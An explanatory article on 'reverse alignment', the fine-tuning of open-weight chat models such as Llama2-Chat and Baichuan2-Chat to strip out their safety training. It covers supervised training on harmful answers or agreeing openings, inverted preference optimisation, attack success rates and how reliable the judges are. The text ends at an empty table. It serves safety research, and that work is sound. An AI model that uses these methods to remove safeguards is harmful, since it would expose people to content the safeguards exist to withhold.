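# Reverse alignment: fine-tuning open-weight language models to undo their safety training

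## Safety training, open weights and how the paper measured harm

Reverse alignment is further training that makes a safety-trained language model answer harmful requests again while it keeps its other abilities. Yi, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*. They studied open-weight models (the paper calls them "open-access"), whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. Safety training adjusts these numbers to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again.

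### How developers make a chat model

A chat model such as Meta's Llama2-Chat goes through three stages of training. In the first, pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports using 2 trillion tokens for this stage, which gives the model most of its knowledge. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question.

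Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer prompts. Annotators write prompts with good replies, and the model trains to reproduce the replies. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 such examples. In preference training, which comes next, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the chat model trains towards higher scores. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons. Baichuan2-Chat, from the Chinese company Baichuan Intelligence, was trained in a similar way. The company's technical report, *Baichuan 2* (2023), describes over 100,000 supervised samples followed by preference training.

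Safety training uses these same two later stages with different data. Meta's annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and paired them with safe replies. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched to comparisons, in which annotators chose the safest of several answers. The model therefore learns to refuse a certain kind of prompt in much the same way as it learns its other behaviors.

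This procedure makes safe answers more likely but doesn't test whether the model can still produce unsafe ones, so the model can keep what it learned before. Meta also deliberately left toxic text in the pre-training data, so that the models could be used for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and because models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour.

Yi and colleagues put harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 38% of one set. The chat version did so for less than 1%. When the base model failed to give a harmful answer, it had often mishandled the instruction rather than refused on grounds of values. So the base model could produce material that the chat version withheld. The further claim that the chat version still holds this material rests mainly on how quickly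 the harmful answers return. After a short course of training on example answers, the chat version's rate rose to 98%.

### What holding the weights allows

*Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes closed from open-weight models by who keeps control of them. People can use a closed model only through its developer's interface, so the developer can monitor its use and can update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall.

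Releasing a model's weights changes what its safety training has to withstand. A company that hosts its model can filter requests and answers, close accounts, and retrain the model when it notices a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get past the safety training). Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and work in private. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Some hosted services sell fine-tuning too, but the training happens on the provider's machines, where the provider can inspect the data and test the result.

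Altering an open-weight model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Touvron and colleagues report 184,320 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for pre-training the smallest Llama 2 model. An attacker gets the trained model for free and only has to fine-tune it, which took a day or two per model in Yi and colleagues' experiments. The attacker can also start with a capable model. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* placed open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

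### The attacker's problem

Yi and colleagues state the aim as an optimisation problem. A template t turns the user's input U into a prompt P = t(U), and the model M returns a response R = M(P). An ideal judge e assigns e(R) = 1 if the response is harmful and e(R) = 0 if it is not. With θ for the model's weights and H for the distribution of prompts with harmful intent (the lettering here is slightly simpler than the paper's), reverse alignment looks for

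θᵣ = argmax over θ of E[ e(M(P; θ)) ], where P is drawn from H.

The goal is to find the weights that maximize the model's expected harmfulness over randomly drawn harmful prompts. Because e is either 0 or 1, this expectation is the probability that a harmful prompt gets a harmful answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of that probability, calculated as the share of harmful test prompts to which a judge says the model gave a substantive answer.

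Nobody can compute e, so an attacker cannot maximise this expression directly. The paper's two methods each replace it with a computable training objective. Reverse supervised fine-tuning (RSFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Reverse preference optimization (RPO) trains it on pairs of answers in which the harmful one is labelled "preferred".

The formula also doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that answered every request with vile but incompetent text could still score well. The paper covers usefulness in its threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker wants harmful answers from a model that can still carry out tasks logically and well. The attacker knows the architecture and every weight, can collect a set of prompts and responses, and has enough computing power for a short fine-tuning run. These requirements are modest, and an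 open-weight release already gives the attacker the required knowledge of the model.

### Models, test prompts and measures of ability

The experiments used Llama2-Chat and Baichuan2-Chat, each at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Four sets of harmful prompts supplied the ASR:

- TDC 2023 has 50 prompts from a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes a red-teaming track, in which entrants tried to draw specified bad behaviours out of a model trained to avoid them.
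- ForbidQ comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, who took its categories from OpenAI's usage policy. They run from hate speech and illegal activity to legal, financial and health advice.
- AdvBench has 520 prompts on topics such as cybercrime and misinformation.
- HarmfulQA is the largest set, with 1,938 questions.

Before any alteration, the four models scored as follows (ASR in per cent).

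| Model | TDC 2023 | ForbidQ | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 4.00 | 43.59 | 0.77 | 29.88 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B | 0.00 | 38.71 | 1.92 | 28.84 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 7B | 4.00 | 36.41 | 3.65 | 27.14 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 13B | 2.00 | 34.87 | 4.04 | 28.90 |

Four other tests measured whether a model stayed useful. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, BBH has 23 kinds of difficult reasoning task, HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and MT-Bench scores replies in multi-turn conversations. The unaltered Llama2-Chat 7B scored 47.15 on MMLU, 34.82 on BBH, 12.20 on HumanEval and 6.70 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Its HumanEval score represents 20 solved problems, so a change of a few points is a difference of a handful of problems.

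These checks matter because an attack that undoes a model's safety training can also make the model less capable. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that jailbreak prompts that get past safety training also tend to make the answers less competent. A model with a high ASR but collapsed ability scores would comply with requests but give answers of little use.

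### Reading an attack success rate

The paper used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each answer counted as a success. GPT-3.5 was given the prompt, the answer and five rules, and it wrote a brief analysis followed by yes or no. An answer to a harmful prompt got a yes only if it contained detailed harmful content. Refusals, unrelated replies and replies that only promised to help got a no. Under the fifth rule, any usable answer to a harmless prompt counted as a success.

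That rule partly explains why the unmodified Llama2-Chat 7B scores 0.77% on AdvBench, or 4 answers out of 520, but 43.59% on ForbidQ. (The paper lists 900 prompts for ForbidQ, but its percentages fit 390, or 30 questions in each of 13 categories; 170 out of 390 gives 43.59%.) Almost all the models answered more often in categories such as financial advice, health consultation and legal opinion. When Yi and colleagues read sample answers from the high-scoring categories, they judged those answers less harmful than the rest. Meta's safety guidelines list unqualified medical, financial and legal advice as a risk, but under them the model should also explain the dangers and then give further information where it can. A careful reply to a health question could therefore follow Meta's rules and still count as a successful attack.

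Other test sets have the same weakness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which an earlier study had reported a 31% ASR for the unmodified Llama2-Chat 7B. Many of the prompts were not requests for anything a provider's policy forbids. Souly and colleagues found unanswerable questions in the set ForbidQ is based on, including a request for a cancer diagnosis that doesn't describe the symptoms. AdvBench is repetitive instead. Of its 520 prompts, 24 are requests for instructions to make a bomb, so it tests fewer independent cases than its size suggests. An ASR on ForbidQ is best read as an increase from a baseline of about 40%, while the baseline on AdvBench is close to zero.

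The judge adds errors of its own. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the criterion that researchers care about from the judge that stands in for it, which is the gap between the ideal e and GPT-3.5. If α is the true rate of harmful answers, then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. They wrote about attacks through prompts, but the arithmetic holds for altered weights too. It also yields some reassurance. GPT-3.5 flagged only 4 of Llama2-Chat 7B's 520 AdvBench answers, so it can hardly have been mistaking refusals for harm at any great rate. Fine-tuned models, though, produce other kinds of text. Yi and colleagues' own examples include answers that agree to help and then deliver nothing, and a judge that handles refusals well may stumble on those.

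Later comparisons of judges give reason for caution here. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six automatic judges on answers that people had already labelled. Judges that asked a language model for a single verdict did worse than those that broke the decision into scored parts. On a set with no refusals, people had labelled as failures about a third of the answers that one single-verdict judge counted as successes. Mu did not test GPT-3.5 with Yi and colleagues' rules, but their procedure, which ends a short analysis with one yes or no, is closer to the single-verdict judges.

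In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical AdvBench answers from two Llama chat models to eight judges. Some of the judges in effect score whether the model followed the instruction, and others whether the output could plausibly cause harm. All eight scored an edit to a model's internals that suppresses refusal far higher than a prompt-based attack, but the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge and the model. A jump from 1% to 98% is therefore safe to read as a large effect, whereas a ten-point difference between two methods may be due to the choice of judge.

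Yi and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers, one from a reverse-aligned model and one from a prompt-based attack, and pick the more harmful one. Two volunteers did the same for 200 pairs, and GPT-4's choices agreed with theirs 92% of the time. The paper reports no agreement figure for GPT-3.5's yes-or-no verdicts, on which every ASR depends.

The researchers had the models choose the most likely token at every step, so each ASR also reflects only one answer per prompt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that sampling more answers can raise the measured rate considerably. The unmodified Llama2-Chat 7B scored 0% on 50 AdvBench requests when it answered each one once. When they randomly sampled 100 answers per request, with the wording unchanged, a judge that scores how specific and convincing an answer is found at least one success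 for half the requests. One wrongly judged answer out of 100 is enough to count a request as a success, so 50% may be too high. Still, the result fits the view that safety training makes harmful answers improbable without removing them, and the 0.77% figure describes only the model's most likely behaviour.

Yi and colleagues trained several of their altered models on material from TDC 2023, AdvBench or HarmfulQA, then tested every model on those three sets and ForbidQ, so some prompts were used for both training and testing. Their tables put an asterisk on each result where training and test data overlap. A high marked score may partly reflect memorised answers, so the same model's scores on the other sets are the fairer measure. ForbidQ was never used for training, so none of its results has an asterisk, but the unaltered models already scored highest on it.

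## Undoing safety training with example answers

Reverse supervised fine-tuning (RSFT) works like instruction tuning but uses different examples. Yi and colleagues tried several kinds, from complete harmful answers to ordinary helpful ones unrelated to harm.

### The training objective

For a prompt x and an example answer y of n tokens, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

L = −log ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁), with j running from 1 to n.

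Here p is the probability that the model gives to the example's next token, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.91. Training changes the weights to make the example's tokens more probable. The formula has no term for harm, so the same procedure can teach a model to refuse or to comply.

Yi and colleagues didn't retrain all the weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. If a layer multiplies its input v by a weight matrix W, LoRA changes the result to

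h = Wv + BAv,

and only A and B learn. For a W with d rows and d columns, A and B together hold 2dr numbers instead of d², where r is much smaller than d. Yi and colleagues chose LoRA because retraining every weight on narrow data can overwrite what a model learned earlier. The added weights don't slow the finished model down either. They also make a small file, which users can download and attach to a model much like a plug-in, as Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) point out in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*.

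### What each kind of data teaches

Full harmful answers teach the model to comply and show it what a detailed reply looks like. Yi and colleagues took their answers from TDC 2023, which supplied 50 harmful requests with 50 answers to each. They rank this type of data as the hardest to collect.

Openings are easier to get. Each example pairs a harmful question with a single sentence that only agrees to help, so the model learns to agree without seeing any harmful answers. The team used 500 ready-made pairs from AdvBench and had GPT-4 write openings for 1,960 questions from HarmfulQA. In another version, the safety-trained model wrote both the questions and the openings, so the attacker needed no outside collection of harmful material.

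The helpful data paired ordinary prompts with good replies. One set was LIMA, with 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and the other was the much larger WizardLM, whose replies came from ChatGPT. Yi and colleagues reasoned that following instructions and refusing some of them are competing goals, so more training on following instructions might weaken refusal.

The table gives results for the two 7-billion-parameter models. The ASR (in per cent) is for AdvBench and depends on GPT-3.5's verdicts.

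| Model | Training data | AdvBench ASR | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat 7B | None (unaltered) | 0.77 | 47.15 | 6.70 |
| | Full harmful answers | 97.88 | 46.54 | 6.33 |
| | Self-written openings | 81.35 | 43.91 | 6.17 |
| | Helpful answers (LIMA) | 1.54 | 46.80 | 6.16 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 7B | None (unaltered) | 3.65 | 52.98 | 5.76 |
| | Full harmful answers | 71.73 | 52.19 | 5.51 |
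| | Self-written openings | 58.85 | 52.90 | 6.12 |
| | Helpful answers (LIMA) | 32.31 | 50.95 | 5.42 |

Fine-tuning on full answers nearly achieved the attacker's goals in the threat model. Llama2-Chat 7B complied with 509 of the 520 AdvBench requests, and its scores fell by less than a point on MMLU and by 0.37 on MT-Bench. It solved 24 HumanEval programming problems, up from 20, perhaps because the TDC answers include some good code. Llama2-Chat 13B changed less, complying with 74.42% of the AdvBench requests, and also kept its abilities.

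Openings had more uneven effects. The AdvBench openings brought Llama2-Chat 7B to 80.96% on the prompts it had trained on, but its MT-Bench score fell to 5.36 and it no longer solved any HumanEval problems. The HarmfulQA openings, though about four times as numerous, raised its AdvBench rate to only 34.81%. Yi and colleagues attributed such differences to the type and quality of the data but didn't isolate the cause. Models that agreed to a request also didn't always produce harmful content. In one of their examples, a Baichuan2-Chat model trained on self-written openings agreed to write false posts about vaccines, then explained that the claim had been debunked.

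### Why an opening can be enough

Safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama2-Chat 7B, and 96.1% of its replies started with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they made its replies start with a refusal, the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. So a base model can look almost as safe as the chat version when only the first few words of its replies are changed.

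The team then compared the predictions of the chat and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The probability of a whole harmful answer h shows why this matters:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂…hₙ | x, h₁).

Safety training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking p(h₁ | x), the probability of the first token, while leaving the other factors almost unchanged from the base model. Anything that gets the model past the first tokens then makes it behave much like the base model. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama2-Chat 7B produced a harmful continuation 42.1% of the time.

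Fine-tuning exploits the same weakness. A chat model assigns very low probability to the first tokens of a harmful answer, so those tokens add the most to the supervised loss and produce the largest changes in the weights. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the first tokens shifted the most, and its ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The openings that Yi and colleagues used for training consist almost entirely of these early tokens.

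A further experiment supports this explanation more directly. Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training objective to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the original model. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the usual objective. A company could apply this constraint on its fine-tuning service, but someone training a downloaded copy can leave it out.

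The shallowness of safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuning undoes it, though. The same team taught Llama2-Chat 7B to return to a refusal after a harmful start, which cut the 42.1% figure to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful data still undid this model's safety training, although less completely in several cases.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) both argue that the pattern arises because the learning signal in training concentrates on early tokens. According to the 2026 paper, once a refusal has begun, its later tokens are so predictable that they teach the model little. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, while *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a reasoning-based training method whose effects on harmful prompts persist well beyond the opening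 of a response. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence comes from selected models and settings and doesn't show that safety training affects only style.

### Harm from helpful data

The LIMA examples split the two model families. They raised Baichuan2-Chat 7B from 3.65% to 32.31% on AdvBench, but Llama2-Chat 7B only went from 4 harmful answers to 8. (Llama2-Chat also resisted inverted preferences, and the next section discusses why.)

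This resistance doesn't extend to all harmless data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-Chat 7B on Alpaca, a common instruction-tuning set, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They retrained all the weights and used a different judge and different test prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Yi and colleagues. The effect also varied with the data in experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, where the same model gave harmful answers 23.4% of the time after training on dialogue summaries but only 3.3% after training on school mathematics. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) likewise found higher attack success rates in Llama 2 and Mistral models after harmless fine-tuning, and higher still when the data included harmful samples. Companies can't easily screen for such harmless data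 because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes, it can pass filters that catch openly harmful examples.

Baichuan2-Chat 13B is the exception to the claim that the attack preserves usefulness. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.68 to between 2.96 and 4.19 in all seven altered versions, including one trained on inverted preferences. Yi and colleagues say that fine-tuning hurt "most variants" of this model and suggest that differences in its parameters may be responsible. The harmful content of the data can't be the main cause, because the version trained on LIMA dropped to 3.90. The versions trained on full answers or openings complied with most harmful requests, but the attack failed in its second aim of keeping the model useful.

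### The raw model as a control

Yi and colleagues also trained the Llama 2 7B base model on the full harmful answers. Its ASR on AdvBench rose from 38.07% to 80.77%. The base model rarely refused even before this training, so a higher ASR after fine-tuning can also reflect that the model got better at answering.

After the same training, the chat version did better than the base model on every measure that matters to an attacker. It reached 97.88% on AdvBench, and its MT-Bench score was 6.33, compared with 3.11 for the altered base model. The developer had trained the chat version to follow instructions, and that ability carried over to harmful requests, so the safety-trained model was the better starting point.

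The untouched base model's harmful answers must have come from pre-training. It is harder to show that the chat version kept the same material, because the full answers could have taught it something new. The self-written openings are better evidence, since they contain no harmful answers and still brought Llama2-Chat 7B to 81.35%. The accuracy of the recovered material is uncertain, because GPT-3.5's rules didn't cover whether the details were correct, and a confident invention could pass.

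### Prompt attacks and unfamiliar requests

Yi and colleagues compared reverse alignment with the strongest prompt-based attacks they could find. For Llama2-Chat, this was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which doesn't change the model's weights. It searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing. Most forms of reverse alignment had a higher ASR than GCG on Llama2-Chat, and GPT-4 rated the answers from most of them as more harmful and more detailed. On Baichuan2-Chat, where handwritten jailbreak prompts already worked well, the two approaches were about equal.

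The comparison somewhat favours reverse alignment. It used only the universal form of GCG, which applies one string to every request, and not the form that searches for a new string each time. The paper also plots the results as bars without giving the values. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured 65.6% for GCG on AdvBench against Llama2-Chat 7B, which is well below 97.88% but means the attack still succeeded on most requests. Altered weights do have a practical advantage that the ASR doesn't measure, because the user can ask in plain words without a special string.

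Yi and colleagues tested whether the altered models had merely learned their training prompts. They sorted 2,898 test prompts by similarity to the training prompts and compared the ASR on similar and dissimilar ones. They call the differences "marginal", which is fair for 21 of the 28 they plot, all 7 percentage points or less. The other seven range from 10 to 28 points and are too large to call marginal.

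The larger gaps don't suggest memorisation, however. All seven are negative, and the caption implies that each gap is the rate for similar prompts minus the rate for dissimilar ones. If so, the models complied more often with unfamiliar requests. The mix of prompts could explain this, because baseline ASR differs widely between the test sets and the split by similarity didn't control for that. Results on separate test sets are easier to interpret. Llama2-Chat 7B, trained on TDC answers alone, still reached an ASR of 97.88% on AdvBench and 96.75% on HarmfulQA.

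### Other supervised attacks

Other teams had already shown that supervised fine-tuning could undo safety training with far less data. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 100 harmful examples and one GPU-hour. They attacked eight chat models from five organisations and tested each on 200 questions from categories absent from the training data. The models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before the attack and to at least 98% afterwards. The training examples were all in English, but the attack also worked in Chinese and French.

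Yang and colleagues retrained every weight, which Yi and colleagues had avoided for fear of damaging the model. Average scores on six ability tests hardly changed. Baichuan2-Chat 13B's average rose from 57.1 to 57.5, so the damage that Yi and colleagues found in this model probably came from their particular data or training.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues needed even fewer examples, and their attack also worked on a closed model. Ten harmful examples, submitted through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples raised Llama2-Chat 7B's rate to 50.0%, and 100 raised it to 80.0%. Another ten examples, which had no toxic content and only presented the model as an assistant that puts obedience first, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 87.3%. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning still has some defences. When the researchers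 mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%.

Lermen and colleagues showed that safety training can be undone in large models too. With one GPU and a budget under $200, they fine-tuned Llama2-Chat 70B, the largest model in the series. On their own set of 783 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 744 to 5, while the model's MMLU accuracy went from 62% to 63%. These refusal counts aren't equivalent to an attack success rate, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give a poor or harmless answer.

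*Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025 NDSS security symposium) compared supervised fine-tuning with other ways of removing safeguards, including rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and editing specific associations stored in the weights. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective. With 100 harmful examples, LoRA raised the ASR of Llama2-Chat 7B by 86 points from a baseline of 2%, about as much as retraining all the weights. LoRA was less reliable with little data. On one set of ten examples, it raised the ASR by 6 points, while full retraining raised it by 32.

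Gong and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning needs harmful answers to learn from. Yi and colleagues' experiments with openings qualify that conclusion and are their paper's main addition to this line of work. Earlier attacks had shown that a small harmful dataset is enough. Yi and colleagues compared several grades of data on the same models and found that an attacker can get most of the effect on Llama2-Chat 7B with questions and openings that the safety-trained model wrote itself.

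## Undoing safety training by inverting preferences

Reverse preference optimization (RPO) inverts preference training by marking the harmful answer in each pair as preferred. Yi and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate scoring model, because it is simpler and more stable than standard preference training. They call the inverted version reverse direct preference optimization (RDPO).

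### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the two-step procedure it replaces. That procedure gives every answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y). It assumes that people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards:

p(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty, scaled by a positive number β, for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before preference training.

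For the model that does best under this penalty, the reward has a simple form:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on x,

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer and π₀(y | x) is the reference model's probability for it. The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels out of the difference. Substituting the rest into the first formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

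L = −log σ( β [ a(y⁺) − a(y⁻) ] ), with a(y) = log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

Training reduces the average of L over all pairs. The log-ratio a(y) is positive when the answer has become more likely than under the reference model, and negative when it has become less likely.

For a safe answer s and a harmful answer h, the two uses of the loss are

- safety training: −log σ( β [ a(s) − a(h) ] )
- RDPO: −log σ( β [ a(h) − a(s) ] )

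RDPO changes only which answer counts as preferred. Yi and colleagues took the preferred, harmful answers from TDC 2023, as they had for supervised training, and used the safety-trained model's own replies as the rejected answers. That model was also the reference, so the penalty for diverging from it pulls the altered model back towards the refusals the attacker wants to remove.

### What the loss rewards

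The table follows one abstract pair. The gap is a(h) − a(s), and multiplying it by β gives the margin, the number inside σ.

| | a(h) | a(s) | Gap | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Harmful answer rises, safe answer falls | +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.688 |
| Both fall, safe answer falls further | −5 | −15 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.688 |

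At the start the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. In the second row the harmful answer has become about 148 times as likely as before (e⁵ ≈ 148), and the safe one has become less likely by the same factor. With β = 0.1 the margin is 1 and the loss has more than halved, to 0.313. With β = 0.001 the margin is only 0.01 and the loss has barely changed. The gap would have to reach 1,000 for the loss to fall to 0.313, so a small β lets training push the model much further from the reference.

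The third row has the same loss as the second, although the harmful answer is 148 times *less* likely than at the start. The loss depends only on the gap, and training can widen the gap by lowering the safe answer's probability faster than the harmful one's. Supervised training can't reduce its loss this way, because that loss falls only when the example answer becomes more likely. In the third row, the supervised loss would have risen by 5.

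Raising the harmful answer's probability may not be enough either, because the model could learn the preference and still almost never give that answer. If an answer with a one-in-a-million chance becomes 148 times as likely, its chance is still only about 1 in 6,700.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed the pattern in the third row and called it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. The preferred refusals became less likely as the loss fell, and some of their probability moved to harmful answers.

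Displacement alone probably doesn't explain where RDPO fails. Razin and colleagues found that displacement is strongest when a model represents the two answers similarly, and that pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tend to be less similar. RDPO mostly uses such pairs. Yi and colleagues plotted ASR and MMLU scores during training, but plotting the probability of the harmful answers would have tested for displacement directly.

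### A split between the two model families

RDPO worked on Baichuan2-Chat and failed on Llama2-Chat. The ASR columns are in per cent.

| Model | Version | AdvBench | ForbidQ | HarmfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-Chat 7B | Unaltered | 3.65 | 36.41 | 27.14 | 52.98 | 5.76 |
| | RDPO | 80.38 | 87.95 | 74.77 | 49.93 | 4.91 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 13B | Unaltered | 4.04 | 34.87 | 28.90 | 56.87 | 6.68 |
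| | RDPO | 58.85 | 71.03 | 65.53 | 52.39 | 2.96 |
| Llama2-Chat 7B | Unaltered | 0.77 | 43.59 | 29.88 | 47.15 | 6.70 |
| | RDPO | 0.77 | 40.51 | 29.93 | 46.34 | 6.41 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B | Unaltered | 1.92 | 38.71 | 28.84 | 53.54 | 6.97 |
| | RDPO | 9.42 | 24.87 | 8.72 | 49.49 | 1.77 |

On Baichuan2-Chat 7B, RDPO produced the highest AdvBench rate of any version, above the 71.73% from supervised training on the same harmful answers. It also hurt the model's usefulness more, with an MT-Bench score of 4.91 compared with 5.51. The 13B model's MT-Bench score fell under every kind of fine-tuning, and the number of HumanEval problems it solved dropped from 39 to 8.

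Llama2-Chat 7B hardly changed. It complied with none of the 50 TDC requests, even though these overlapped with its training data, so a failure to generalise to new prompts doesn't explain the result. The quality of the harmful answers doesn't explain it either, since supervised training on them had worked on the same model.

The 13B version of Llama2-Chat had a slightly higher ASR on AdvBench after RDPO, at 9.42%, but its ASR on ForbidQ and HarmfulQA fell well below that of the unaltered model. These low rates are better evidence of a broken model than of a safe one, because its MT-Bench score dropped from 6.97 to 1.77, below even the Llama 2 7B base model's 2.38. A model that can no longer hold a conversation gives few answers that the judge would count, so its ASR falls whether or not it refuses anything. After reading sample answers, Yi and colleagues also write that RDPO often changed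 nothing or produced invalid responses on deeply safety-trained models. The damage to the 13B model was uneven, since it lost only four points on MMLU and solved one more programming problem than before.

### Why Llama2-Chat might have resisted

Yi and colleagues suggest that β may explain the split. They used larger values for Llama2-Chat than for Baichuan2-Chat, which would have kept Llama2-Chat closer to the reference model. But they chose β through a search that also tried smaller values on Llama2-Chat, so the larger value is partly a result of how the model responded to RDPO and is a poor explanation of that response. Both Llama2-Chat models also ended up with the same β, yet one barely changed and the other broke down.

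Their next candidate explanation is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. Baichuan2-Chat 7B had a much lower perplexity on the harmful TDC answers than the other three models. If those answers were already fairly likely, a little fine-tuning might have been enough to make the model produce them, which would fit its 80.38%. But perplexity can't explain the result for Baichuan2-Chat 13B, whose perplexity was not especially low and whose AdvBench rate still rose to 58.85%.

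The researchers also measured gradient norms, which indicate how much small changes to each layer's weights affect the loss on harmful answers. In Llama2-Chat, the norms were largest in the early transformer layers, which process the text in context. In Baichuan2-Chat, they were largest in the embedding layer, which converts each token into numbers without using context. Yi and colleagues infer that safety training may have changed how Llama2-Chat analyses content but boosted or suppressed particular words in Baichuan2-Chat.

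This measure separates the two families, but so would almost anything else that differs between Meta's models and Baichuan's. Four models from two developers amount to little more than two independent cases. Gradients are also largest where a change would have the most effect, which may not be where the original safety training acted. All three explanations are correlations, and only the gradient pattern matches the split without an obvious exception or circularity. Yi and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. Testing the gradient explanation would require applying different safety training to copies of the same base model and then attacking each copy.

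Although Llama2-Chat resisted RDPO, its safety training isn't necessarily hard to reverse. Supervised training reversed it. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) reversed safety training in several model families, including Llama 2, without any further training.

### Inverted preferences on newer models

Later comparisons suggest that the weakness of inverted DPO isn't specific to Llama2-Chat. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same harmful answers using two methods. Supervised training reached an ASR of 84.28%, while DPO with the harmful answers preferred reached 42.41%. The DPO-trained model tended to repeat the harmful prompt instead of answering it. This can happen because a model can reduce the DPO loss by moving away from refusals without learning to write the preferred answer.

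In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison, testing six methods on four models newer than those Yi and colleagues studied. Four methods were supervised (LoRA and three other lightweight techniques), and the other two were DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Zhang and colleagues put 1,900 harmful questions to each altered model and used three judge models to classify every reply. The unsafety score is the share of replies that a majority of the judges classified as unsafe. The table also includes supervised training of all the weights, which Zhang and colleagues added as a check.

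| Model | Unaltered | LoRA | DPO | ORPO | Supervised, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
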